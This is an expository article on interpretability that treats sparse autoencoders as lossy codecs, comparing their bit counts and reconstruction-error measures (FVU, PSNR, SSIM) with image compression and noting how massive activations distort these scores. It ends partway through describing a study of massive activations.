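# Interpretability as lossy compression: what sparse summaries of a model discard, and which fidelity measures can detect it

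## Activations, sparse dictionaries and lossy codecs

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. A modern language model has too many of these numbers for anyone to read, so researchers work from summaries. One common tool for making them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the larger network's internal state as a short list of parts. People can name some of these parts, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The SAE can rebuild the internal state from the list, but only approximately, much as a JPEG file only approximates the original photograph. Researchers can therefore ask the same questions about an SAE that engineers have long asked about image compression, namely how much information is lost and whether the loss matters.

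### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often use as a test case, each activation has 768 entries. Many image models work the same way, with small patches of a picture in place of tokens. Later layers compute from these vectors, so describing them faithfully would do much to explain the network.

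Reading an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction (a blend of neurons) and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

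*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

It is less certain whether large language models do the same. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in such models as a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can respond to mixtures even in networks trained to have no superposition. But an SAE requires only the weaker condition that each activation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a large set.

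### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

Researchers call that stock the dictionary. Training an SAE finds the dictionary and a quick way to tell which of its entries a given activation contains.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

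$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and multiplying the activation by a row scores how well the two match. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ recentres the activations before the matching, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ adjusts how strong a match must be for its score to be positive. ReLU then sets negative scores to zero. In a well-trained SAE nearly all of $z$ is zero, and the code consists of the few nonzero entries and their positions.

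The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of feature $i$. The decoder adds up these directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. It is deliberately simple so that a person can consider each feature without tracking how it interacts with thousands of others.

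Training runs over a very large collection of activations (8 billion of them in Bricken and colleagues' case) and adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, and it pushes the code to be short. Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active features, whose average per activation is called L0. But a count changes in jumps and provides no slope for training to follow, so the sum of strengths replaces it. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve this penalty without changing the copy, so implementations typically hold every direction at length one.

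A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have four entries and the dictionary has six directions, all of length one:

- $d_1 = (½, ½, ½, ½)$
- $d_2 = (½, -½, ½, -½)$
- $d_3 = (½, ½, -½, -½)$
- $d_4 = (½, -½, -½, ½)$
- $d_5 = (0, 1, 0, 0)$
- $d_6 = (0, 0, 0, 1)$

Suppose the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as its templates. The activation $x = (3.1, 1.1, 2.9, 0.9)$ then has six scores: 4, 2, 0.2, 0, 1.1 and 0.9. Keeping the two largest gives the code "feature 1 at strength 4, feature 2 at strength 2", which the decoder turns into $4d_1 + 2d_2 = (3, 1, 3, 1)$. The reconstruction error is $(0.1, 0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$, with a squared length of 0.04.

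The scores for features 5 and 6 come almost entirely from overlap with the first two features, and the encoder has to filter out this interference. Reading the neurons directly would not have helped, because the first neuron's 3.1 is the sum of 2 from feature 1, 1 from feature 2 and a leftover 0.1, and the split can't be recovered from 3.1 alone.

The TopK rule keeps a fixed number of the largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues used it instead of the penalty, so their training loss is the squared error alone. They did this partly because it lets the researcher set L0 directly instead of searching for a good $\lambda$, and partly because the penalty shrinks every strength toward zero, even for features that are clearly present. In the toy case with $\lambda = 0.4$, the code that minimises the penalised loss has strengths of 3.8 and 1.8, while TopK gives 4 and 2. The penalised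 code's squared error is 0.12, three times that of the TopK code. On real activations, Gao and colleagues also got better copies from TopK than from the standard version at the same L0, and the gap widened as the dictionaries grew. The largest SAE they trained has 16 million features and works on activations from GPT-4.

An SAE's encoder selects features in one quick pass. Older dictionary learning methods run a separate search for every activation and can find better codes. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods but set them aside, partly because of poor scaling and partly because they worried that a strong enough search might recover features the network itself can't access. The reconstruction would then be more accurate, but the code would describe features the network never uses.

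### What a lossy codec does

A codec is a pair of procedures, one that turns data into a smaller file and one that turns the file back into data. A lossless codec, such as the one used for PNG images, returns every bit unchanged. A lossy codec returns an approximation, so the file can be much smaller.

Baseline JPEG, a familiar lossy codec, works through a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, according to the Library of Congress' *JPEG DCT Compression Encoding, Baseline*. A discrete cosine transform re-expresses the 64 pixel values of a block as 64 amounts, one for each of 64 fixed wave patterns that range from a flat tone to a fine check. The pixels can be recovered from these amounts, apart from tiny rounding errors. In most photographs, the amounts for the fine patterns are close to zero. The codec then divides each amount by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number, which engineers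 call quantization. With a step size of 10, an amount of 12 is decoded as 10, and an amount of 3 is decoded as 0. Quantization causes nearly all the loss, and a sensible choice of step sizes puts that loss where the eye will hardly notice it. The last stage compresses the whole numbers without further loss.

The rate of a lossy codec is the number of bits it uses per pixel or per block. Its distortion is a chosen numerical measure of how far the copy is from the original, most often the mean squared error. In Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory, each level of distortion that a user will accept has a smallest rate that can achieve it. The theory takes the measure of distortion as given and provides no way to test whether it tracks anything the user cares about.

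### The SAE as a codec

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this picture to SAEs by imagining someone sending activations to a friend who will tolerate some error. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) use nearly the same set-up in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. The sender and receiver agree on the SAE beforehand, the sender transmits only the code, and the receiver runs the decoder. Distortion is the mean squared reconstruction error, and L0 is a rough proxy for the rate. The rate does not include the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues do count the bits needed to send the decoder, but only once, so its share of the bits per activation shrinks as more activations are sent.

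| JPEG | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| A block of pixels | An activation |
| Wave patterns that every decoder holds | The dictionary of feature directions |
| Rounding small amounts to zero | Zeroing weak features, by TopK or by the penalty |
| The compressed file | The code: active features and their strengths |
| Original picture minus decoded picture | The reconstruction error |

One row of the table is a looser match than it looks, because JPEG has 64 patterns for 64 pixels, whereas an SAE has far more features than the activation has dimensions. For one set of GPT-2 activations, with 768 entries each, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an SAE with 25,000 features. Written out in full, its output $z$ would be more than thirty times as long as the activation. An ordinary autoencoder avoids this by forcing the data through a middle layer with fewer numbers than the input, as Peng, Movva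 and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. An SAE compresses only because almost all of its numbers are zero. In the GPT-2 case about 65 features are active per token, so the code has to record 65 strengths and which features they belong to. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that this takes about a quarter of the bits of the raw activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the ordering that makes this possible: there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. The saving would disappear if the number of active features rose toward 768.

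Width can also make the compression look better than it is. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active feature, by having a dictionary entry for each possible activation. It would be like an image codec whose decoder already contains every photograph, so that the compressed file is just a serial number. L0 and squared error would both look excellent, but nobody would learn anything from the code. This hardly matters for JPEG, because people look at the decoded picture and never at the file, but it matters for an SAE because people read the code itself.

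The activation that an SAE compresses has already been compressed once by the network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the network and the SAE as two nested rate–distortion problems. The network's layer has limited width and has to carry what the task requires, so distortion there is damage to task performance. For the SAE, distortion is the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. Dropping a component with small magnitude therefore adds little to the SAE's error, even though the network may rely on that component heavily.

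### What a small error leaves open

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports reconstruction quality in a typical way. It encodes image-patch activations of 768 numbers each with a dictionary of 8,192 features, and reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on test data, meaning that the reconstructions reproduce all but 0.22% of the activations' variation around their mean. The paper interprets this as evidence that the code "preserves most of the information from the original activations".

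That inference may be right, but it doesn't follow from the number alone, as the toy activation shows. Its squared length is 20.04 and the squared error was 0.04, a loss of about 0.2%. (Explained variance is a slightly different statistic, because it pools many activations and measures from their mean, but it has the same weakness.) The error vector $(0.1, 0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$ is exactly $0.2\,d_3$, so the activation contained a third, weakly active feature that the code lost completely. Suppose feature 3 marks that a sentence is negated, and a later layer responds strongly to it. Then losing that 0.2% could reverse the network's answer, whereas an error with the same squared length of 0.04, in a direction that no later layer uses, would have no effect on the answer.

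Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE with any reconstruction error may fail to capture the features that matter most for the network's behaviour. A low error shows that the reconstruction is close to the original by one measure. It is harder to determine which losses that measure can miss and what other measurement would reveal them.

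## Counting the bits a sparse summary uses

Judging a reconstruction error requires knowing the code length, because any lossy codec can lower its error by using more bits. If JPEG's step size falls from 10 to 1, for example, a coefficient of 12 is decoded as 12 instead of 10, but the file has to store larger numbers, which take more bits. Similarly, an SAE reconstructs activations more accurately when it can use more features for each one. An SAE with a lower error than another may therefore have a better dictionary, or it may just have a longer code. To tell which, researchers have to compare the SAEs at the same code length or the same error.

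*How Small Can We Go?* (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 activations stored in several low-precision formats and compared them with SAEs trained on the full-precision originals. With a naive 4-bit format, the SAE had an L0 of 38.2, against 18.6 for the SAE trained on the originals. Any difference between those two SAEs could come from the extra active features rather than from the storage format, so the paper reports the 4-bit result but leaves it out of its conclusion.

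### The rate–distortion function

Shannon's theory compares a codec with the best one possible. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, give the standard definition, which in this section's symbols is

$$R(\delta) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})]\,\le\,\delta} I(x;\hat{x})$$

Here $d$ measures distortion, and $\delta$ is the average distortion that the user will accept. The term $p(\hat{x}\mid x)$ is the probability that a codec returns the copy $\hat{x}$ for the original $x$. The mutual information $I(x;\hat{x})$ is the average number of bits of information that the copy gives about the original. The minimum is the smallest mutual information a codec can have while keeping the average distortion within $\delta$. Some codec achieves the distortion $\delta$ at any rate above $R(\delta)$, provided that it encodes long enough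 runs of data together, and no codec achieves it at any lower rate. Yan and colleagues proved this for sources with finitely many symbols and verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step.

The curve slopes down and flattens out, so each further cut in distortion takes more bits than the last. It reaches zero bits at the distortion a decoder can achieve without receiving anything. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a source emits 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, and returning 1 in place of 0 counts as a distortion of 2. A decoder that always returns 1 needs no bits and has an average distortion of 0.6. With squared error, the best fixed answer is the mean activation, and its error equals the variance of the activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error divided by that variance, so a code that uses no bits can achieve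 an FVU of 100%.

Mencattini and colleagues write the corresponding function for SAEs as

$$R^{*}(\delta) = \inf\big\{\, \mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert_0 \;:\; \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \le \delta \,\big\}$$

This is the smallest L0 with which any SAE of a given class can keep the mean squared error within $\delta$. Unlike Shannon's minimum, which is taken over every possible codec, this one is taken only over SAEs, so another kind of codec might achieve a lower minimum. It also counts features instead of bits. Picking one feature from a dictionary of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and from a dictionary of a million about 20, but L0 counts each as one.

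### The bits in a GPT-2 code

Ayonrinde and colleagues replace L0 with a count of bits. They rely on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which says to choose, among the explanations that are accurate enough, the one that takes the fewest bits to state. They call an SAE chosen this way an MDL-SAE. For an SAE with $D$ features in its dictionary, they estimate the description length of one activation as

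$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Each active feature needs $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it and $B$ bits for its strength. An openly available SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 has $L_0 = 65$ active features out of $D = 25{,}000$. At $B = 7$ bits per strength (an 8-bit number without its sign bit, since strengths are never negative), each active feature takes $14.6 + 7 = 21.6$ bits, and the whole code takes about 1,405 bits. About two-thirds of those bits identify the active features.

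Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly, again at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. (Activations do have negative entries, and a sign bit for each would raise this to 6,144.)

Ayonrinde and colleagues also count the bits for the extreme case of a dictionary with one entry per possible activation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training data came in sequences of 128, so the dictionary has 50,257<sup>128</sup> entries, exactly one of which is active each time. The paper gives the total as 13,993 bits, but its formula gives about 2,006. Identifying the entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and the strength adds 7. When a reader asked about the figure, they explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7 instead of adding. With the correction, the SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three, as they noted in their reply, but the giant dictionary now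 needs far fewer than the raw activation.

None of these totals includes the dictionary itself. At 7 bits per number, the SAE's dictionary takes 25,000 × 768 × 7 bits, or 134.4 million. Each token saves 5,376 − 1,405 = 3,971 bits compared with sending the activation directly, so the savings offset the dictionary's size after roughly 34,000 tokens, a tiny amount of text by the standards of SAE training. Over 8 billion activations, the number that Bricken and colleagues trained on, a dictionary of this size would add less than 0.02 bits to each. The savings would never offset the size of the giant dictionary, because it has far more entries than anyone will ever have activations to send.

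The size of the dictionary matters more when a working system uses sparse codes to save memory. Language models store vectors for earlier tokens as they generate text, and the Lexico method compresses these vectors with a sparse dictionary. Lexico can adapt by adding entries, but *FAD-KV* (2026) treats the resulting growth as a bottleneck and replaces old entries instead, which keeps the dictionary the same size.

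### The same comparison at equal distortion

The SAE reduces the code from 5,376 bits to 1,405, but its reconstructions have an FVU of 7%, while the directly sent activation is close to exact. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair for this reason. A fairer comparison would measure how many bits an ordinary codec needs if it may also lose 7% of the variance.

Rate–distortion theory has an exact answer for a Gaussian source, one whose values follow a bell curve. For a single number with variance $\sigma^2$, the minimum is

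$$R(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}$$

Each extra bit per number cuts the squared error to a quarter. A set of 768 independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance has no features or other structure for a codec to exploit. Encoding it at 7% FVU takes 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits. The SAE uses 1,405, only 5% less. Most of the apparent fourfold compression therefore comes from accepting the error, and any good codec could achieve that part of the saving.

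At 7% FVU, 768 numbers of equal variance also never need more than 1,473 bits, whatever their distribution. This follows because a Gaussian source is the least compressible one with a given set of variances and correlations, as Asnani, Bharadia and colleagues (2012) note in *Lossy Compression of Quality Values via Rate Distortion Theory*, a paper on storing DNA sequencing data.

For a fixed total variance and permitted error, unequal variances can only reduce the number of bits needed. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) describes the classical version of the optimal scheme, reverse water-filling. The codec sets a common level of distortion, uses no bits on components whose variance is below it, and uses ½ log₂(variance/level) bits on each of the others. Suppose two components have a total variance of 16 and may have a total squared error of 2. If both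 have variance 8, each needs 1.5 bits, for a total of 3. If the variances are 15 and 1, the codec can drop the second component and use 1.95 bits on the first. An ordinary codec could therefore need well under 1,473 bits for GPT-2's activations if they vary much more in some directions than in others and the codec knows those directions.

The SAE's figure would fall too, because 1,405 bits is an upper bound that includes the order of the 65 active features, which carries no information. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the possible sets of active features, so identifying one set takes $\log_2\binom{D}{L_0}$ bits. For the GPT-2 SAE this is about 647 bits instead of 950, which lowers the total to roughly 1,100. Lossless entropy coding would save more by giving shorter labels to features that are active often. However, 1,473 is a theoretical limit that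 real codecs approach only by encoding many activations together. We can't tell from these figures which approach would produce the shorter code in practice, but they do show that the SAE is a modest compressor.

The features that are easiest to name need not compress best. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (2008) compared ways of re-expressing small patches of photographs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variance as possible. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose strengths are as independent as possible, which for photographs are short edges at various orientations. PCA, with suitable scaling, gave the best trade-off between bits and error, even though an oriented edge is easier to describe than a typical principal component.

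The SAE is therefore worth having only if people can understand its code. A short code is not evidence of this, because a receiver who can run GPT-2 could recompute every activation from the input text, which takes under 16 bits per token to send, and would learn nothing about how the network works.

### Fewer features or fewer bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues build readability into their account with a condition they call independent additivity. If $e$ stands for the explanation of a code, the condition is

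$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

A person should be able to understand each active feature separately and combine those explanations to understand the whole code. Otherwise they would have to learn how features interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs. The SAE's decoder meets this condition for activations because it adds up the features' separate contributions. A powerful nonlinear decoder might allow a shorter code, but each number's meaning could depend on all the others.

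The condition also determines how to count bits. If each feature has to make sense separately, the number of bits used to describe it should not depend on the other features, so Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate the entropy of each feature's strengths and add the results. Entropy is the average number of bits an ideal lossless code needs. For a feature that is either on, with probability $p$, or off, it is $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$.

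Bits and L0 can then rank dictionaries differently. Larger dictionaries tend to divide broad features into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits add a useful distinction, but Bricken and colleagues also found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues study the simplest case, with two concepts, A and B, that are each either present or absent. An SAE can learn one feature for each concept and use both when A and B occur together. It can also learn three features, "A only", "B only" and "both", of which at most one is active at a time. The reconstructions are identical, but the split always lowers L0 by the probability that A and B occur together. The table gives the result when each concept occurs on 10% of tokens.

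| A and B occur together on | Features in the dictionary | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (as by chance) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of tokens | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% of tokens | A only, B only, both | 0.12 | 0.685 |

When the concepts are unrelated, splitting makes the code sparser but longer, so MDL favours the two original features. When they usually occur together, "both" is common enough that giving it its own feature shortens the code. This second result depends on coding each feature separately. A codec that exploited the correlation would need about 0.680 bits with either dictionary, so splitting would save nothing. Whether the bit count favours splitting therefore depends partly on the rule about how people read features, and someone who doubts the rule has less reason to accept the count.

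Nested concepts make L0 and the bit count disagree in the other direction. Training pushes an ordinary SAE to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", since at most one of them is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose first sending whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, whether "bird" is too. This always takes fewer bits, even though L0 goes up because a bird now activates two features. The encoder and decoder must both know the hierarchy.

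They tried the MDL approach on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and values of L0 until all had about the same squared error on test images, rounded the strengths to roughly 5 bits, and computed each SAE's description length from the entropies. SAEs in the middle of the range had the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits. Wider, sparser SAEs had features that resembled whole digits from the training set. The features of narrower SAEs with a higher L0 were small fragments that were harder to interpret.

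This is encouraging, since nobody designed the procedure to look for strokes. But it is one small dataset, and strokes were judged to be the better features by eye. The best SAE may also depend on how much error is tolerated, because one SAE's rate–distortion curve may cross another's. In discussing their work, Ayonrinde and colleagues said they would expect such crossings, at least in the version with a constant bit rate, though they hadn't tested this rigorously.

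Training every SAE to the same error is laborious, so Fel and colleagues instead fix a distortion and add to each code's bit count the bits that would be needed to reduce its remaining error to that level. The total covers which features are active, their strengths, this correction, and a share of the dictionary. They used it on DINOv3, an image model, to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose directions come in blocks that switch on together. The main comparison allowed an FVU of 20%, which left DINOv3's activations essentially as useful for classifying images.

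Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the best size was usually two to four directions. The saving comes largely from the labels. Choosing 48 single features from 24,576 takes about 497 bits, while choosing the same features as 16 blocks of three from 8,192 blocks takes about 164. Fel and colleagues are more confident that blocks give shorter descriptions than they are about the exact block size, because description length changed little around the minimum. Even so, the SAE codes behind the GPT-2 figures may be longer than necessary simply because a single direction is the wrong unit.

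### Counting effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses entropy to measure a whole layer instead of one activation. It adds up the strengths of each feature over many inputs and divides by the total for all features, which gives feature $i$ a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is then

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4 effective features. If one has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

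The paper interprets $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. But $F$ can exceed that minimum, because two features that always occur together at equal strength count as 2, although a single neuron could carry both. The paper acknowledges that its calculation treats features as independent, and it recommends comparing counts made with the same SAE settings rather than taking any one count literally.

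The measure worked well for comparisons where reference values were available. In 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, the counts from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' own weights. In another test, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept rising, which the paper attributes to feature splitting.

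The results on other networks are more exploratory. In the first MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 SAE features were active at some point, but the paper's text gives an effective number of 5,600. One of its charts shows a peak of 10,000 for the same layer, so the absolute figure is uncertain. Small networks that reversed or sorted sequences never had more than one effective feature per neuron, even when the researchers compressed them until they failed. In a network learning modular arithmetic, the effective count dropped sharply just as the network began to solve examples it had not seen in training.

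The most surprising result came from training networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a network. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to these inputs, training on them should reduce the number of effective features. It often did on tasks with ten classes, by up to 60%. On tasks with two classes, the number rose instead, by up to 100%. Wider networks were also more likely to gain features than to lose them.

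## Scoring the reconstruction with PSNR and explained variance

Once two SAEs use codes of the same length, researchers can compare how accurately they copy activations. However, the raw squared error depends on the scale of the data. If every activation in a layer doubled, the error would quadruple with no change in how well the SAE works. Image engineers usually compare the error with the largest value a pixel can take, which gives PSNR. Interpretability researchers usually divide it by the variance of the activations, which gives FVU. Both scores can improve without the copy becoming more accurate, and in many language models this effect on FVU is large.

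### From squared error to decibels

For an image with $N$ pixels $x_i$ and a decoded copy with pixels $\hat{x}_i$, the mean squared error (MSE) and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) are

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here $L$ is the largest value a pixel can have. An 8-bit greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so $L = 255$. If every pixel of the copy is off by 8 grey levels, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(65,025/64), or about 30 decibels (dB). The scale is logarithmic, so cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 dB and halving it adds about 3 dB. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, point out that PSNR adds no information beyond the MSE unless the images have different ranges.

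Putting the variance $\sigma^2$ in place of $L^2$ gives the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Since FVU is the MSE divided by the variance,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} = -10\log_{10}\mathrm{FVU}, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = \mathrm{SNR} + 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The GPT-2 SAE from the previous section has an FVU of 7%, so its SNR is 11.5 dB. The aircraft study's explained variance of 0.9978 is equivalent to an SNR of 26.6 dB.

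The extra term in PSNR depends only on the original picture. For a photograph whose pixels have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, it is about 14 dB, so a PSNR of 30 dB means an FVU of 2.6%. For a foggy scene with a standard deviation of 10, the extra term is 28 dB, and the same PSNR means an FVU of 65%. Replacing the foggy scene with a plain grey rectangle would already give a PSNR of 28 dB.

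The peak is 255 for every 8-bit image because the file format sets it. Activations are floating-point numbers with no comparable ceiling. Someone could use the largest value in the data as the peak, but if a single outlier is 1,000 times the typical value, squaring it raises the ratio of squared peak to mean squared error by a factor of a million. That adds 60 dB to the PSNR of every SAE, regardless of how accurate its reconstructions are.

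FVU doesn't require a peak value, which is a good reason to prefer it for activations. But outliers also raise the variance, which FVU divides the error by. Suppose one activation in 1,000 is 1,000 times as long as the others. The variance is then about 1,000 times what it would be without the outliers. If an SAE reconstructs the outliers well enough to keep its average error the same, its FVU falls by a factor of about 1,000, an improvement of 30 dB. Language models produce activations somewhat like this, as described below.

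### Equal errors and unequal images

Image researchers' main complaint about PSNR is that it relies on squared error, which can be a poor guide to how good an image looks. Wang and Bovik altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways, adjusting six of the changes until the MSE was between 306 and 313, a PSNR of about 23 dB. Raising the brightness or stretching the contrast left the picture looking good, while blur, random noise and heavy JPEG compression visibly damaged it. Small shifts and rotations produced MSEs of up to 873 with almost no loss of perceived quality.

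They trace this to assumptions about the signal that are built into squared error. For example, MSE doesn't depend on the sign of each pixel's error, so adding 20 to every pixel gives the same MSE as randomly adding or subtracting 20, although the first only brightens the picture and the second covers it in noise. MSE also weights every pixel's error equally, whereas people notice noise on a smooth cheek much more than in a textured background. Nor does it depend on the order of the pixels, so scrambling the original and the copy in the same way leaves it unchanged.

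The objection about order matters little for activations, because their entries have no natural order, but the objection about equal importance matters a great deal. Wang and Bovik give this second objection a geometric form that applies to any vector. They treat an image of $N$ pixels as a point in $N$ dimensions, so all copies with the same MSE lie on a sphere around the original. Starting from one noisy copy, they searched the sphere by computer for the best and worst images according to another quality measure, and found images of very different quality. How bad an error is therefore depends on its direction as well as its length, as it did for the toy activation.

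PSNR is still useful for narrower comparisons. *Scope of validity of PSNR in image/video quality assessment* (Huynh-Thu and Ghanbari, 2008) found that PSNR is a valid measure of quality as long as the video content and codec type stay the same. Its correlation with viewers' judgements drops sharply when the content changes. *Peak signal-to-noise ratio revisited* (Korhonen and You, 2012) attributes much of this drop to a systematic shift in which some content gets higher PSNR values than other content at the same perceived quality. It also found that PSNR could perform about as well as more complex measures when the content was fixed and the distortions were of typical kinds.

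More recent data fit this account. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, compared quality measures with human judgements of five pictures compressed by six codecs. PSNR's correlation with the judgements was 0.81 overall and 0.88 when they analysed each source picture separately.

For an SAE, fixed content means the same layer of the same model, run on the same tokens, and a lower FVU is then reasonable evidence of a better copy. Comparing FVUs across layers or models is less reliable because the content differs, as it does when comparing the PSNR of a foggy scene with that of a city street.

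The best-known alternative to squared error is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches $x$ and $y$ from the same place in the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

The three factors compare the patches' brightness (the means $\mu$), contrast (the standard deviations $\sigma$) and structure (the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$), and the small constants prevent division by numbers near zero. The score for a whole image is usually the average over all patches, and it is 1 only for identical images. In the Einstein example, it was 0.99 for the brighter picture and 0.58 for the noisy one, which matches their appearance much better than MSE does. But it fell to between 0.40 and 0.55 for the shifted, rescaled and rotated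 pictures that still looked fine. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that the index can give unexpected or undefined results for realistic images, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) notes that common implementations differ in their design choices. For images compressed with JPEG's cosine transform, SSIM may add less than it seems to. Martini shows in *Measuring objective image and video quality* that SSIM is in many cases a content-aware version of PSNR and can be estimated from PSNR. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* that existing measures tend to saturate at high quality, where the remaining differences are subtle.

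SSIM relies on neighbouring pixels, so it can't be applied directly to activations. The approach of Helmrich, Bosse and colleagues (2020) is more promising for SAEs. They keep the squared error but give more weight to the parts of a video where viewers will notice errors. Weighting an SAE's error in the same way would require knowing which directions the network is sensitive to.

A score can also favour methods that optimise something similar to it. Hegazy and Gabr (2026), in *Image Thresholding*, examined two standard rules for choosing the brightness threshold that separates a picture's foreground from its background. Otsu's rule minimises the variance within each group of pixels, which is close to minimising squared error, while Kapur's rule maximises entropy. Across every possible threshold in 500 photographs, Otsu's criterion had an average correlation of 0.99 with PSNR, compared with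 0.68 for Kapur's, and its correlation was higher in every photograph. Ranking the two rules by PSNR therefore favours Otsu's. Most SAEs are trained to minimise squared error, so FVU gives them a similar advantage over dictionaries trained for some other purpose.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector become extremely large at a small number of tokens, often including the first token of the text. These values are called massive activations. Early layers produce them largely regardless of the text's topic, and later layers attend heavily to the tokens that have them. In the middle layer of GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have these very long activation vectors.

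Massive activations are rare, but they can account for nearly all the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the middle layers of ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama-3.1 and two of Gemma-2. The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

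The TopK SAEs for each model were trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation had entries, and at most 64 features were active at once. There were usually five SAEs per model, which differed only in the random seed that set the starting weights and the order of the data.

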